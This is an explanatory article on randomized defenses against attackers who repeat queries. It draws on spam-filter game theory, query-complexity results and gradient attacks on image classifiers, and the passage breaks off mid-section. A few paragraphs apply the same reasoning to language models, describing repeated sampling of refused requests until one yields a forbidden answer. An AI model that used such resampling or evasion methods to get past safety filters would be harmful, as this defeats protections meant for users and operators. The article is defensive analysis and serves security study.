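# Randomized defenses against attackers who can repeat their queries

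## Random decisions and the attacker who tries again

A randomized defense is a filter, classifier or model whose decision about an input depends partly on a random draw. The same e-mail may reach the inbox once and land in the junk folder the next time. Engineers proposed such defenses for spam filters in the early 2000s, and researchers later built them into image classifiers. Language models pick their words at random, so they behave like randomized defenses whether or not anyone intended it.

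An attacker who knows exactly how a filter will respond can write a message that gets past it, and randomizing the response takes away some of that knowledge. But most attackers can try again, and many can do so at almost no expense. A defense that works well against a single try may do badly against a hundred, because the attacker can use the repeated tries to measure the odds or keep going until one succeeds. Spam filtering is the easiest example to follow because the whole decision depends on one number.

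### The score and the threshold

SpamAssassin is a widely used open-source spam filter. According to its help page *Adjusting Rule Scores*, it tests a message against a list of rules, adds up the scores of the rules that apply, and classifies the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, by default 5.0.

Filters that learn from examples mostly have the same shape. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describe one common type, the naive Bayes filter, as a set of word weights and a threshold. The weight of a word w is

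log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ],

so a word that turns up more often in spam than in legitimate mail pushes the total up, and a word more typical of legitimate mail pulls it down. The decision boundary is the line between the messages that the filter blocks and those that it passes. Where to put it is a compromise. A lower threshold catches more spam and also more good mail, and the second mistake is much the worse one: Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, ran their experiments with a penalty for losing a good message that was 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for letting a spam through.

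A spammer whose message scores 5.2 against a threshold of 5 has a gap of 0.2 to close. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the easiest set of changes that would close such a gap, assuming the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Real spammers seldom do, so Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many test messages a spammer without that knowledge would need.

Spammers can easily test a filter. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that a spammer can open a dummy account with the webmail provider, send messages to it and see where they end up. Mail servers also leak information through non-delivery reports and error codes, as Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) mentions. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observe in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that even a bare "Request denied" lets someone map which inputs a system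 accepts. In each such test, called an attempt or query, the attacker submits one input to the defended system and sees at least whether it got through.

Seeing a spam filter's verdicts can help an attacker get past it with fewer changes. Lowd and Meek tried to disguise spam by padding it with innocent words, using filters trained on mail from Microsoft's Hotmail service. With well-chosen guesses and no feedback, they needed up to 150 added words to get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters. When they could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough. They found useful words by taking a message that the filter only just counted as spam, adding one word, and checking whether the message now passed.

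### Adding chance to the decision

That trick works because the filter always gives the same message the same answer. If the filter instead adds a small random number to each score before comparing it with the threshold, a spammer whose borderline message passes after a one-word change cannot tell whether the word or the random number made the difference. Barreno and colleagues expected randomization to increase the attacker's work in this way, but also to raise the filter's own error rate. They left the right amount of randomization as an open problem.

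The effect of repeated attempts depends heavily on when the system makes its random draw. With fresh randomness, the system draws again at every attempt, so an input that fails once can pass the next time. With fixed randomness, the attacker does not know the draw, but it stays the same for a given input, recipient, period or deployment. For example, a filter could pick one number for each mailbox and add it to every message that arrives there. Tying the number to the recipient is one of the options in Microsoft's patent *Obfuscation of spam filter*.

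Against a spammer who sends only one message, a defense that makes a new random draw for each query works as well as one that reuses a single draw. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, note that the fixed draw was also random when it was made, so average accuracy on a single try is the same. The two defenses perform differently only when the spammer tries again.

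### A message that scores 5.2

Suppose a filter has a threshold of 5 and adds noise to each score, drawn uniformly from −1 to +1 (every value in that range is equally likely). Without the noise, the filter would always block a message that scores 5.2. With the noise, the message passes whenever the draw is below −0.2. Draws from −1 to −0.2 cover 0.8 of a range that is 2 wide, so each copy passes with probability 0.4. This is the per-attempt success probability, p. For any score s between 4 and 6, p = (6 − s)/2.

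A patient spammer can do two things with this, if the noise is fresh.

An attacker can estimate the probability that the noise hides by repeating a query and averaging the results. The spammer sends 100 copies to the dummy account and finds about 40 in the inbox. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.05. If the spammer also knows how wide the noise is, they can invert the formula to get s = 6 − 2p, which puts the score at 5.2, give or take 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

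The spammer can then repeat the exercise with an edited message. If the edit removes a word worth 0.1 points, the pass rate rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and the spammer must send roughly 800 copies of each version before a gap of that size is two standard errors above zero. The noise makes the spammer do this extra work, but it also reveals information. A filter without noise would have blocked both versions, at 5.2 and 5.1, and the spammer would have learned nothing about which was closer to passing. With the noisy filter, the pass rate gives a rough measurement of distance from the boundary. Nelson and colleagues thought randomized classifiers seemed harder to evade, since each query gives only limited information, but added that no one knew whether they provably require more queries.

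The other option is resampling: repeating attempts until one succeeds, with no need to learn anything from the failures. One copy passes with probability 0.4, at least one of two with probability 0.64, and at least one of five with probability 0.92. On average the spammer needs 2.5 copies. For k independent attempts with the same p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows quickly with repeated attempts, even when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of attempts to get language models to answer requests they normally refuse, gives the example of p = 0.01. At that rate, 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time.

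If each mailbox has a fixed draw, neither approach works by repetition alone. If the dummy account drew +0.3, every copy of the message totals 5.5 there and gets the same result. The spammer can still edit the message until it passes, because the filter no longer varies within that mailbox. But a message that only just passes there has been fitted to that mailbox's draw, and may be blocked in mailboxes with different draws.

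The table gives the chance of getting at least one copy into a single mailbox, for messages with different scores.

| Score | No noise, any number of copies | One copy, with noise | Ten copies, fresh noise | Ten copies, fixed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 100% | 75% | over 99% | 75% |
| 5.2 | 0% | 40% | 99% | 40% |
| 5.8 | 0% | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 6.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

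### One success or reliable success

Whether a 40% pass rate is good for a spammer depends on the spammer's goal. It is rather poor for a mass mailer, whose income depends on volume. *Spamalytics*, by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, set out to measure the conversion rate of spam, the probability that a message ends in a sale. It reported 28 sales from almost 350 million messages over 26 days, or one sale for every 12.5 million messages (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of spam*, 2008). It still estimated that a spam network the size of Storm, one of the big ones at the time, took in about $7,000 a day. One copy in one inbox is worth practically nothing to such a business, and a filter that discards 60% of the copies removes roughly 60% of the sales.

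Other attackers need only one success. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer from a language model does not care how many refusals come before it. Lucas and colleagues study such attackers in settings where querying takes few resources and carries little risk, but the reward for success is high.

In the example, a mass mailer who wants every copy delivered has to bring the score below 4, because a message at 4.5 already loses a quarter of its copies. The noise has in effect lowered this attacker's threshold from 5 to 4. An attacker who needs only one success can use any score below 6, given enough copies that each get a fresh draw. Messages scoring between 5 and 6, which the filter would always block without noise, now eventually get through, so the threshold for this attacker has in effect risen to 6.

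Dropping the noise and setting the threshold at 4 would stop both attackers at 4, but it would also block every legitimate message that scores between 4 and 5. The noisy filter blocks only some of those messages, but it does so at random, which is hard to explain to the people affected. Legitimate senders also rarely send ten copies of a message, so they are less likely than the spammer to get through on a later attempt.

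The mass mailer can also resample. If the noise is fresh for each copy, sending five copies to every recipient would get the 5.2 message into 92% of mailboxes, but it would take five times the volume and many people would receive the message two or three times. If each mailbox has its own fixed draw, five copies would reach the same 40% of mailboxes as one copy.

According to a University of New Mexico primer, a language model writes by giving every possible next word or word fragment a probability and then drawing one. A model that refuses a request once may therefore answer it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request under twenty sampling settings. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests produced different outcomes across settings, varying between refusal, partial answer and full answer.

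### Four questions about a randomized defense

If the system makes a new draw at each attempt, at least one of ten copies of the 5.2 message will almost certainly pass. If the draw is fixed, all ten copies get the same result.

If the attacker needs only one success, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which can be close to certainty even when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is low. If the attacker needs many successes, as in a mass mailing, the relevant measure is p itself, which is roughly the share of messages that arrive.

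The formula for k attempts holds only if every attempt has the same chance of passing and one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. An average pass rate of 40% could also come from a hundred messages of which 40 always pass and 60 never do, and repeating any of those 60 would never work. The defender can also recognise a hundred identical copies as one campaign much more easily than a hundred reworded ones.

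In the example, the attacker loses nothing when an attempt fails. Nelson and colleagues treat queries as a burden on the attacker, because large numbers of them take resources and arouse suspicion, and they note that attackers respond by opening several accounts or by slowing down. If every blocked message carried a one-in-ten risk of losing the attacker's only account, the sender of the 5.2 message would still get a copy through before losing the account about 87% of the time. An attacker with p = 0.01 would succeed about 9% of the time, whereas without that risk they would eventually succeed if they kept trying.

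## Hiding the decision boundary from a spammer who gets one try

Randomization is most likely to work against a spammer who must edit a message and commit to one version without first testing whether it gets past the filter. The early theory of randomized filters mostly assumes this kind of attacker, although the people who first suggested randomization were mainly concerned with a different attack.

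### The suggestion of 2006

Barreno and colleagues considered attackers who feed a filter misleading training examples to move its decision boundary. An attacker who wants one message to pass has to push the boundary beyond that message. If the boundary's position is partly random, the attacker cannot tell how far to push it and has to do more work to be confident that the message will pass. The argument suits attacks that depend on one or a few messages, since even a small shift of the boundary can change whether those messages pass. They also listed randomization as a defense against attackers who leave the training alone and search for a message that passes, but they gave no separate argument for that case.

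They attached the condition that the attacker gets only imperfect feedback from the filter. They also called their whole discussion of defenses speculative, and left open how much randomness would be worth the extra errors. The one precedent they cited came from digital watermarks, hidden marks in a file that software can verify. Randomizing the threshold in the verification software increased the number of probes an attacker needed to remove the mark.

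### What an edit is worth to the spammer

Two years later, Biggio, Fumera and Roli gave the suggestion a formal basis in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. They used a game that Dalvi and colleagues had devised, in which a filter and a spammer each try to maximize their own expected payoff. The argument for hiding the boundary depends on a few assumptions about the spammer.

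The spammer gains G when a spam message passes and, in the simplest version, nothing when the filter blocks it. The spammer loses W by changing the message. Part of that loss may be effort, but part is damage to the advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it stops helping to sell the product. The spammer can alter only spam, and only after the filter is trained. Each side moves once. The defender trains the filter assuming that nobody will tamper with the mail, and the spammer then chooses the edits.

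A spammer who knows the boundary finds the easiest edit that gets the message through, and makes that edit if W is less than G.

Now suppose the defender picks the boundary at random from a set of possible ones. The spammer knows the set and the odds but not the outcome. If an edited message would pass under a share q of the possible boundaries, weighted by their odds, the spammer values the edit at

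qG − W.

The edit is actually worth G − W if the message passes the boundary in use, and −W if it doesn't. So whenever q is strictly between 0 and 1, the spammer undervalues an edit that would work, by (1 − q)G, and overvalues an edit that will fail, by qG.

Either error can lead to a bad choice. The spammer may leave a message alone when an easy edit would have got it through, or make an edit that achieves nothing. They may even edit a message that would have passed and get it blocked. But a wrong valuation hurts the spammer only if it changes what they do, and an edit that takes little enough effort will look worthwhile at almost any odds.

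Biggio and colleagues address the objection that real spammers rarely know the decision boundary, so the defender may have nothing left to hide. They reply that making the boundary even less predictable still helps. They also concede that too much randomization may make the filter so poor that the defender loses more than the secrecy gains.

### Two possible boundaries

The paper's worked example has a gain of 5 and two equally likely boundaries, one lenient and one strict. A small edit costing 3 gets the message past only the lenient boundary, while a large edit costing 6 gets it past both.

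| Choice | Profit if the boundary is lenient | Profit if the boundary is strict | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the message alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small edit, cost 3 | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |
| Large edit, cost 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The small edit has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5, so the spammer does nothing. That is the right decision if the filter is using the strict boundary, but if it is using the lenient one, the spammer misses a profit of 2 and the filter stops a message it could not have stopped had the spammer known which boundary was drawn.

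A permanently strict filter would also have stopped this spammer, but like any lowered threshold it would block all the legitimate mail between the two boundaries. The randomized filter blocks only about half of that mail, and the defender could use the lenient boundary even more often. The small edit stops being profitable once the chance of a lenient boundary falls below 60%, because 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the filter needs to be strict only a little more than 40% of the time. Neither fixed boundary can both stop the spammer and let some of this legitimate mail through.

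The advantage depends on how much the spammer gains from a delivered message, though. If the gain is less than 3, the spammer won't edit the message even with full knowledge of the filter. If it is more than 6, the large edit becomes the best choice. At a gain of 8, for instance, the small edit has an expected profit of 1 and the large edit a certain profit of 2. The message then gets through whichever boundary is in use, and randomization only makes the spammer spend 6 where 3 would sometimes have been enough. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) describe the benefit similarly in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, saying that the attacker has to make more changes to keep the same expected success rate.

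### The experiment with SpamAssassin

Biggio and colleagues tested the idea on the TREC 2007 collection, which holds 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages. They used SpamAssassin with its 619 rules and its usual threshold of 5. To create uncertainty, they computed 100 sets of weights for the rules. They trained each set on its own random sample of 1,000 messages and treated blocking a legitimate message as 100 times worse than missing a spam message. The defender then picks one set uniformly at random.

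The spammer in this experiment knows the threshold, the score that each rule gives each message, all 100 sets of weights, and that the sets are equally likely. The only thing they don't know is which set was drawn.

Biggio and colleagues simulated the spammer's changes instead of rewriting actual e-mails, because tailoring changes to 619 rules was not feasible. The simulated spammer could lower the score of any rule. It gained 5 for each delivered message, minus the number of points it removed, so removing up to five points in total was worthwhile if that made delivery certain. They measured the results on the last 55,419 messages in the collection, which they had not used for training.

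| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default SpamAssassin, no attack | 9.78% | 0.15% |
| New weights, no attack | 0.97% | 0.69% |
| New weights, spammer knows the draw | 19.55% | 0.69% |
| New weights, draw hidden | 11.21% | 0.69% |

Hiding the draw removed about 45% of the extra missed spam that the attack caused. That is a large reduction for a defense that needs no new rules. Even with the draw hidden, the filter still missed more than eleven times as much spam as it did without an attack.

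The harm randomization does to legitimate users is harder to judge from these figures. The share of blocked legitimate mail is the same in the last three rows because the spammer never touches legitimate mail and all three use the same 100 sets of weights. The rise from 0.15% to 0.69% came from the new weights, and would have occurred even if the defender had announced the draw. Randomization hurts users through the differences between the sets. Their rates of blocked legitimate mail had a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points around the average of 0.69%, so a random pick sometimes gave users a noticeably worse filter than another pick would have. Biggio and colleagues chose the sample size of 1,000 messages to balance the spammer's uncertainty against the filter's accuracy.

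They considered their results pessimistic for the filter, since a real spammer would have to estimate the odds and could not work out the best edits on the same messages used for the test. The freedom to lower any score also favors the spammer. However, the assumption that the spammer never sends a test message or a second copy strongly favors the filter.

### How much randomness, if there is only one move

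Later work partly answered the question of how much randomness to use. In 2014 Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, studied a defender who picks a detection threshold at random and an attacker who chooses how aggressive to be. Their running example is an attacker guessing passwords on a server. More guesses per second bring a larger reward, but if the defender notices, they block the attacker's IP address.

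Let r be the attacker's reward for going unnoticed and c the penalty for being caught. An attack stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches

r / (r + c).

In one of their examples, the penalty is 1 and the reward rises from 1 for the weakest attack to 1.5 for one of medium strength. The defender then needs to catch the weakest attack half the time and the medium one 60% of the time. A random threshold can achieve both rates because a stronger attack exceeds more of the possible thresholds. Lisý and colleagues found that this pushes rational attackers towards weaker attacks and substantially lowers the defender's expected cost. The result holds even if the attacker knows the odds and owns a copy of the detector, as long as the drawn threshold stays secret.

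If the penalty is zero, the formula gives a detection rate of 100%, meaning that only certain detection will deter an attacker. The deterrent comes from what the attacker loses by failing. The spam example has no explicit penalty, but the effort of editing the message acts as one, because the spammer has spent it whether or not the message arrives.

Vorobeychik and Li had asked when choosing at random between two classifiers beats settling on one. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2017) reached a stronger conclusion for another one-move game. They found that the defender has to randomize, typically over a range of thresholds whose odds can be calculated. But they say spam filtering doesn't fit their model. In their game the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, as with a malicious app that makes money before the store removes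 it, whereas a spam message that goes straight to the junk folder earns nothing.

Some gains from randomized training don't come from hiding the boundary. Rota Bulò and colleagues let both the filter and the attacker randomize during training, and the resulting filter held up better on the TREC 2007 mail than a standard one. They tested it against an attacker with perfect knowledge of the filter, so secrecy cannot explain the improvement. They attribute it to more even weights, because the spammer has to change more words when no single word counts for much. A competing method without randomness also produced more even weights and also held up better.

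Randomization also has a theoretical limit. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that face small adversarial changes to their inputs. It shows that for any randomized classifier with two possible verdicts, some deterministic classifier performs better. This doesn't overturn the two-boundary example, where the spammer weighs the drawbacks of each edit against the gain. It does mean that a defender who sees an improvement from randomizing should ask whether a better fixed filter would have done more.

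### Sending a second copy

The proof by Biggio and colleagues covers a game in which each side moves once. They also mention a repeated game, in which the defender retrains the filter in response to the spammer's edits and the spammer then edits again. They do not analyze what happens when the spammer sends the same message twice. The calculation below extends their two-boundary example to that case and is not a result from their paper.

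Suppose the filter draws a new boundary for every copy. Extra copies are free, the spammer pays for the small edit once, and a single delivery earns the whole gain of 5. With two copies, the chance that at least one meets the lenient boundary is 75%. The expected profit is

0.75 × 5 − 3 = +0.75.

Sending a second copy makes the edit worth making. With three copies the expected profit is 1.375, and with many copies it approaches 2, which is what the spammer would earn if the boundary were always lenient.

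Suppose instead that the defender makes one draw and tells the spammer the result. Half the time the boundary is strict and the spammer gives up. The other half, the spammer makes the small edit and earns 2. The spammer's average profit is therefore 1, and the message arrives 50% of the time. So fresh randomness lets more messages through than announcing a single draw if the spammer sends two copies, and from three copies on it is also more profitable for the spammer.

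The defender can respond by using the strict boundary more often. Using it a little over 40% of the time was enough to deter a spammer who sends one copy, but deterring one who sends two copies takes about 63%, and ten copies about 91%. At 91%, the filter blocks almost as much legitimate mail as a permanently strict one would, even though the reason to randomize was to block less of it.

If the defender draws the boundary once and keeps it, sending a second copy doesn't help, and the expected profit stays at −0.5. But the spammer can instead send a test message as a probe. It doesn't have to sell anything, so the spammer is free to write it to fall between the two boundaries. If it passes, the boundary is lenient and the small edit will earn 2. If it is blocked, the spammer skips the edit and saves its cost. Provided the same draw applies to the test account and the real targets, one probe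 raises the expected profit from 0 to 1, so the spammer would pay up to 1 for it.

A spammer would need longer to find out which of the 100 sets of weights is in use. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so six test messages can tell apart at most 64 sets, and the spammer may need seven or more to be sure. Someone with a dummy account can easily send that many, and a spammer who has identified the set is back in the situation where the filter missed 19.55% of spam.

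Barreno and colleagues had made imperfect feedback a condition from the start. Biggio and Roli wrote in the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), almost a decade after their experiment, that it was still an open question how much a filter's random answers hinder a spammer who does send test messages.

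## Averaging out the noise with repeated queries

Biggio and Roli's open question has a fairly definite answer when the filter draws fresh noise for every message. A spammer who can send test messages can learn everything about the filter except how the next draw will turn out. The noise increases the number of test messages the spammer needs by an amount that is easy to estimate.

### Counting queries without noise

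Lowd and Meek measured a filter's security by the number of queries, or test messages, an attacker needs. Their attacker begins with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. Each change to the attacker's ideal message makes it less valuable to the attacker, and deleting the product's name might reduce its value more than deleting some other word. The attacker wants the version that gets through with the least loss of value. They count a type of filter as easy to attack if the number of queries grows polynomially, which means no faster than a fixed power of the number of features the filter looks at. If the number doubled with each extra feature, the attack would soon become impractical.

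Linear filters, which add up weights and compare the total with a threshold, are easy to attack in this sense. Suppose first that each feature can take any numerical value. The attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the message that passes. With n features, the verdict must flip within n queries, and the feature that flipped it must carry some weight. A binary search on that feature then produces a message almost exactly on the decision boundary. From there, the attacker moves every other feature in turn and records how far it has to go before the verdict flips, which gives its weight relative to the others. Since scores and costs both add up across features, the lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

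Words are either present or absent, which makes the problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. The attacker can manage without knowing this by starting from a message that passes, then repeatedly undoing one change or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still passes. If all changes count equally, the final message has at most twice the minimum number of changes.

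All these procedures assume a filter without noise.

### What the noise adds

Take the filter with a threshold of 5 and noise between −1 and +1, and the message that scores 5.2 and passes 40% of the time. Deleting a word worth 0.3 points lowers the score to 4.9 and raises the pass rate to 55%. To detect this, the spammer sends n copies of each version and compares the pass rates. The standard error of the difference is

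√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n] ≈ 0.70 / √n.

The true difference of 0.15 equals two standard errors when n, the number of copies of each version, is 87, so the spammer needs to send roughly 90 of each. If the spammer then keeps the version that passed more often, they will pick the wrong one about 2% of the time.

If the defender doubles the width of the noise, so that it runs from −2 to +2, the same deletion moves the pass rate only from 45% to 52.5%. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many copies, about 350 of each version. In general, if the noise reaches w points either way and the word is worth d points, the spammer needs about

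8 × (w / d)²

copies of each version, as long as both pass rates are somewhere near a half.

With the narrower noise, testing 100 candidate words takes about 9,000 messages instead of 100, because the spammer sends about 90 copies of each message. The number of copies rises only slightly with the number of words. A spammer who tests more words will want fewer mistakes per word, and cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.1% takes about 210 copies instead of 90. For a given noise width and a given smallest difference worth detecting, an attack that needs polynomially many queries without noise therefore still needs only polynomially many with it.

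Noise has a larger effect on an attacker who wants high precision. In a binary search without noise, one more query halves the remaining error, but with noise, halving the error takes four times as many copies. Plain averaging therefore fails the stricter definition of an efficient attack used by Nelson and colleagues, which allows the number of queries to grow only polynomially in the logarithm of the precision. This may not matter much to a spammer, who doesn't need a score to three decimal places to delete a word worth 0.3 points.

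The noise makes the filter block some legitimate mail. Doubling the width of the noise raises the share of legitimate messages blocked from 25% to 37.5% at a score of 4.5, and from zero to 12.5% at a score of 3.5. To make the spammer send 100 times as many copies, the defender would need noise between −10 and +10. The filter would then block a quarter of the legitimate messages that score zero and pass a quarter of the spam that scores 10.

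The randomized watermark detectors that Barreno and colleagues cited are an earlier case, in which the extra probes likewise bought the defender time.

### What counts as success against a random filter

When Nelson and colleagues asked whether randomized classifiers provably take more queries to evade, they first had to define the attacker's goal again. "The cheapest message that passes" has no clear meaning if a message passes only some of the time. They proposed that the attacker should look for the message x that minimizes

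A(x) + λ P(f(x) = '−'),

where A(x) is the cost of the changes, f(x) is the filter's verdict, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about the verdict.

The printed formula seems to contain an error. The paper uses '−' for the verdict of normal mail, so the second term makes a message less attractive the more often it passes. The formula should also reduce to Lowd and Meek's definition when the filter has no noise, but as printed it adds λ for every passing message, which makes the minimum too high by λ. The definition works if '−' is replaced with '+', the verdict for a blocked message, and x ranges over all messages. It then also fits the paper's remark that if λ is too small, the best choice is trivially the unedited message.

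In the corrected version, λ is the spammer's loss when the filter blocks the message. Suppose the spammer also loses one unit for each point removed from the score. Starting from 5.2 with noise between −1 and +1, each point removed lowers the chance of being blocked by one half, which reduces the expected loss from blocking by λ/2. If λ is above 2, the spammer does best to edit until the score reaches 4 and the message always passes. If λ is below 2, the spammer does best to leave the message unchanged, with a 40% chance of passing. For an attacker who can try again without penalty, λ is very small, so there is little reason to edit.

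They asked in particular about two groups of filters: those with a fuzzy band of some width around an ordinary boundary, like the example filter, and those that use probability models such as logistic regression to produce their verdicts.

### The part that averaging cannot recover

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) studied how well an attacker can learn a randomized scheme. The defender trains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input, using the same probabilities each time. The attacker sees a long record of inputs and verdicts and looks for the single rule that best predicts the verdicts.

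Without randomization, the attacker can learn the defender's rule as accurately as they like. Vorobeychik and Li proved that if a defender can efficiently learn to separate good inputs from bad ones, an attacker can use the same learning method to copy the result. If the defender switches between two classifiers, the attacker can still learn efficiently, but is left with an error of

D × min(p, 1 − p),

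where D is the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree, and p is the chance that the defender uses a particular one of them. The attacker's best prediction is to copy whichever classifier the defender uses more often. That prediction fails when the defender happens to use the other one and the two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs and the defender uses one of them 70% of the time, the attacker's error is 3%. With even odds it is 5%.

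More queries won't reduce that 5%. Even an attacker who knows both classifiers and the exact odds has the same error, because that error comes entirely from a random draw the defender hasn't made yet. After sending a million copies, the spammer in the running example knows very precisely that the message passes 40% of the time, and still can't tell whether the next copy will pass. But knowing the probabilities is enough to work out which edits help and how far the score has to fall before every copy passes.

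This result addresses a slightly different question from Nelson and colleagues'. Vorobeychik and Li's attacker copies the defender's rule for typical inputs, while a spammer wants one message that passes the filter with little change from the intended spam. Still, the result shows that randomization does not make the scheme exponentially hard to learn.

The remaining error also shrinks as the classifiers improve. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 2% of inputs can disagree on at most 4% of them, which leaves the attacker with an error of 2% or less. Vorobeychik and Li saw this effect with spam classifiers trained on the Enron e-mail collection. They switched at random between two classifiers, each using half of the features. The attacker's copy was noticeably worse than when the defender used one classifier, but the difference shrank as the defender trained on more mail and the two classifiers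 grew more alike.

Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually either randomize evenly between the two classifiers or use only the better one, rather than shift the odds gradually as the better classifier's lead grows. As the defender uses the worse classifier more often, the attacker's error and the defender's own error both rise linearly until the odds are even. So if using the worse classifier a little is worthwhile, using it more is better still, up to even odds. Beyond that point, the attacker's error falls again.

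Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker tailors an input to get past one of the classifiers, the defender does best to choose each classifier with equal probability, but the benefit can be small. The tailored input also gets past the other classifier unless the two disagree on it, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 − D/2, where D is the probability that they disagree. If D is 4%, the attack succeeds 98% of the time. An attacker who can find an input that both classifiers misjudge succeeds every time, whatever the odds of choosing each one. Against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without selecting them individually, the defender usually does best to use the more accurate classifier alone.

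### Uncertainty that queries use up

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs. The attacker knows the task and the training method but not the training examples or the random choices made during training, so the classifier could be any of the many that training might have produced. The attacker tries to find small changes to inputs that cause at least half as many errors as someone with full knowledge could.

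Suppose any one plan of attack works against at most one in 2^k of the possible classifiers. The attacker then needs about k yes-or-no answers to choose the right plan, just as the spammer facing 100 possible sets of SpamAssassin weights needed about seven test messages. Głuch and Urbanke express this in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the decision boundary is before the attacker sends any queries.

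The entropy depends heavily on the type of classifier. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training example, so each part of its boundary depends on the training examples nearby. In one of Głuch and Urbanke's test problems, attacking this classifier takes a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. If the defender instead separates the classes with a straight line, an attacker can find the line with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

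In this theory, the randomness is fixed during training, before the attack begins, so each informative answer permanently rules out some of the possible classifiers. If the filter also draws new noise for each query, the number of possible classifiers stays the same, but each answer is less informative. The earlier calculation represents this effect as a multiplier.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a way to add randomness to any classifier while at most doubling its error rate, but the method's guarantee is weak for images. The number of queries that an attack is guaranteed to need is proportional to the distance between the classes, divided by the size of the attacker's change and by the square root of the number of input values. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, with a square root of about 388. Ignoring a constant factor, the method guarantees that an attack needs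 at least ten queries only if the attacker's changes are almost 4,000 times smaller than the distance between the classes.

### Sending every probe five times

An attacker often doesn't need to measure the noise. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, simulated an attacker who sends each probe five times and keeps only the probes that the classifier accepts every time.

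In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, the defender trained 50 linear classifiers, each on a random half of the features. The system accepted each input with a probability equal to the share of classifiers that voted "legitimate". The attacker submitted test inputs, then generated new attacks that resembled the accepted ones. The researchers ran this on five datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots, and measured the share of attacks that the system accepted.

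Randomization reduced that share by 22.9% on average against an attacker who took every answer at face value. An attacker who repeated each query regained 16.7% and ended within 5.1% of the result against the same kind of system without randomization.

This attacker needs only five repeats, compared with 90 in the spam example, because they aren't trying to detect a small difference. An input that the system accepts half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of passing five times in a row, while one that it accepts 99% of the time has a 95% chance. The test therefore removes most of the inputs in the uncertain band and keeps those well inside the accepted region. That is enough for an attacker who can use any accepted input. A spammer who has to stay close to a particular sales pitch may have no version that far inside the region, and would need finer measurements.

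### Averaging gradients in image classifiers

Most of the later evidence comes from image classifiers. An attacker can often make one misclassify an image by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which small pixel changes raise the model's error fastest. A common attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in that direction while keeping the total change below a limit.

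Several groups tried to disrupt this attack by randomly rotating, rescaling or otherwise altering each image before classification. The gradient that the attacker computes then belongs to one random alteration, and may point the wrong way for the next. The standard response is expectation over transformation, which means averaging the gradient over many random draws. If L is the model's error on the altered image, the attacker draws m alterations at each step and follows

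(1/m) × (gradient of L for draw 1 + … + gradient of L for draw m).

This is the spammer's averaging applied to directions instead of pass rates. An attacker with a copy of the model can also do the averaging on that copy, without querying the real system.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether the averaging was necessary. They attacked five published defenses that earlier researchers had broken by averaging, but used only one random draw per step. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against a defense that randomly rescales images, the earlier attack had used 30,000 gradient computations, while an attack without averaging reached a 100% success rate with 200. An attack that takes many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so the errors largely cancel.

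Explicitly averaging several draws at each step did help against stronger noise. In one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%.

Strong noise also makes the classifier less accurate, so defenders usually retrain it on noisy images. Gao and colleagues found that retraining removes much of the protection. When they retrained a model defended by several random transformations in a row, its accuracy rose above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They explain this with a simple model in which each input is a single number, centered on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The defender adds noise that shifts the input by 1 on average. The table shows the results of their formulas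 for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

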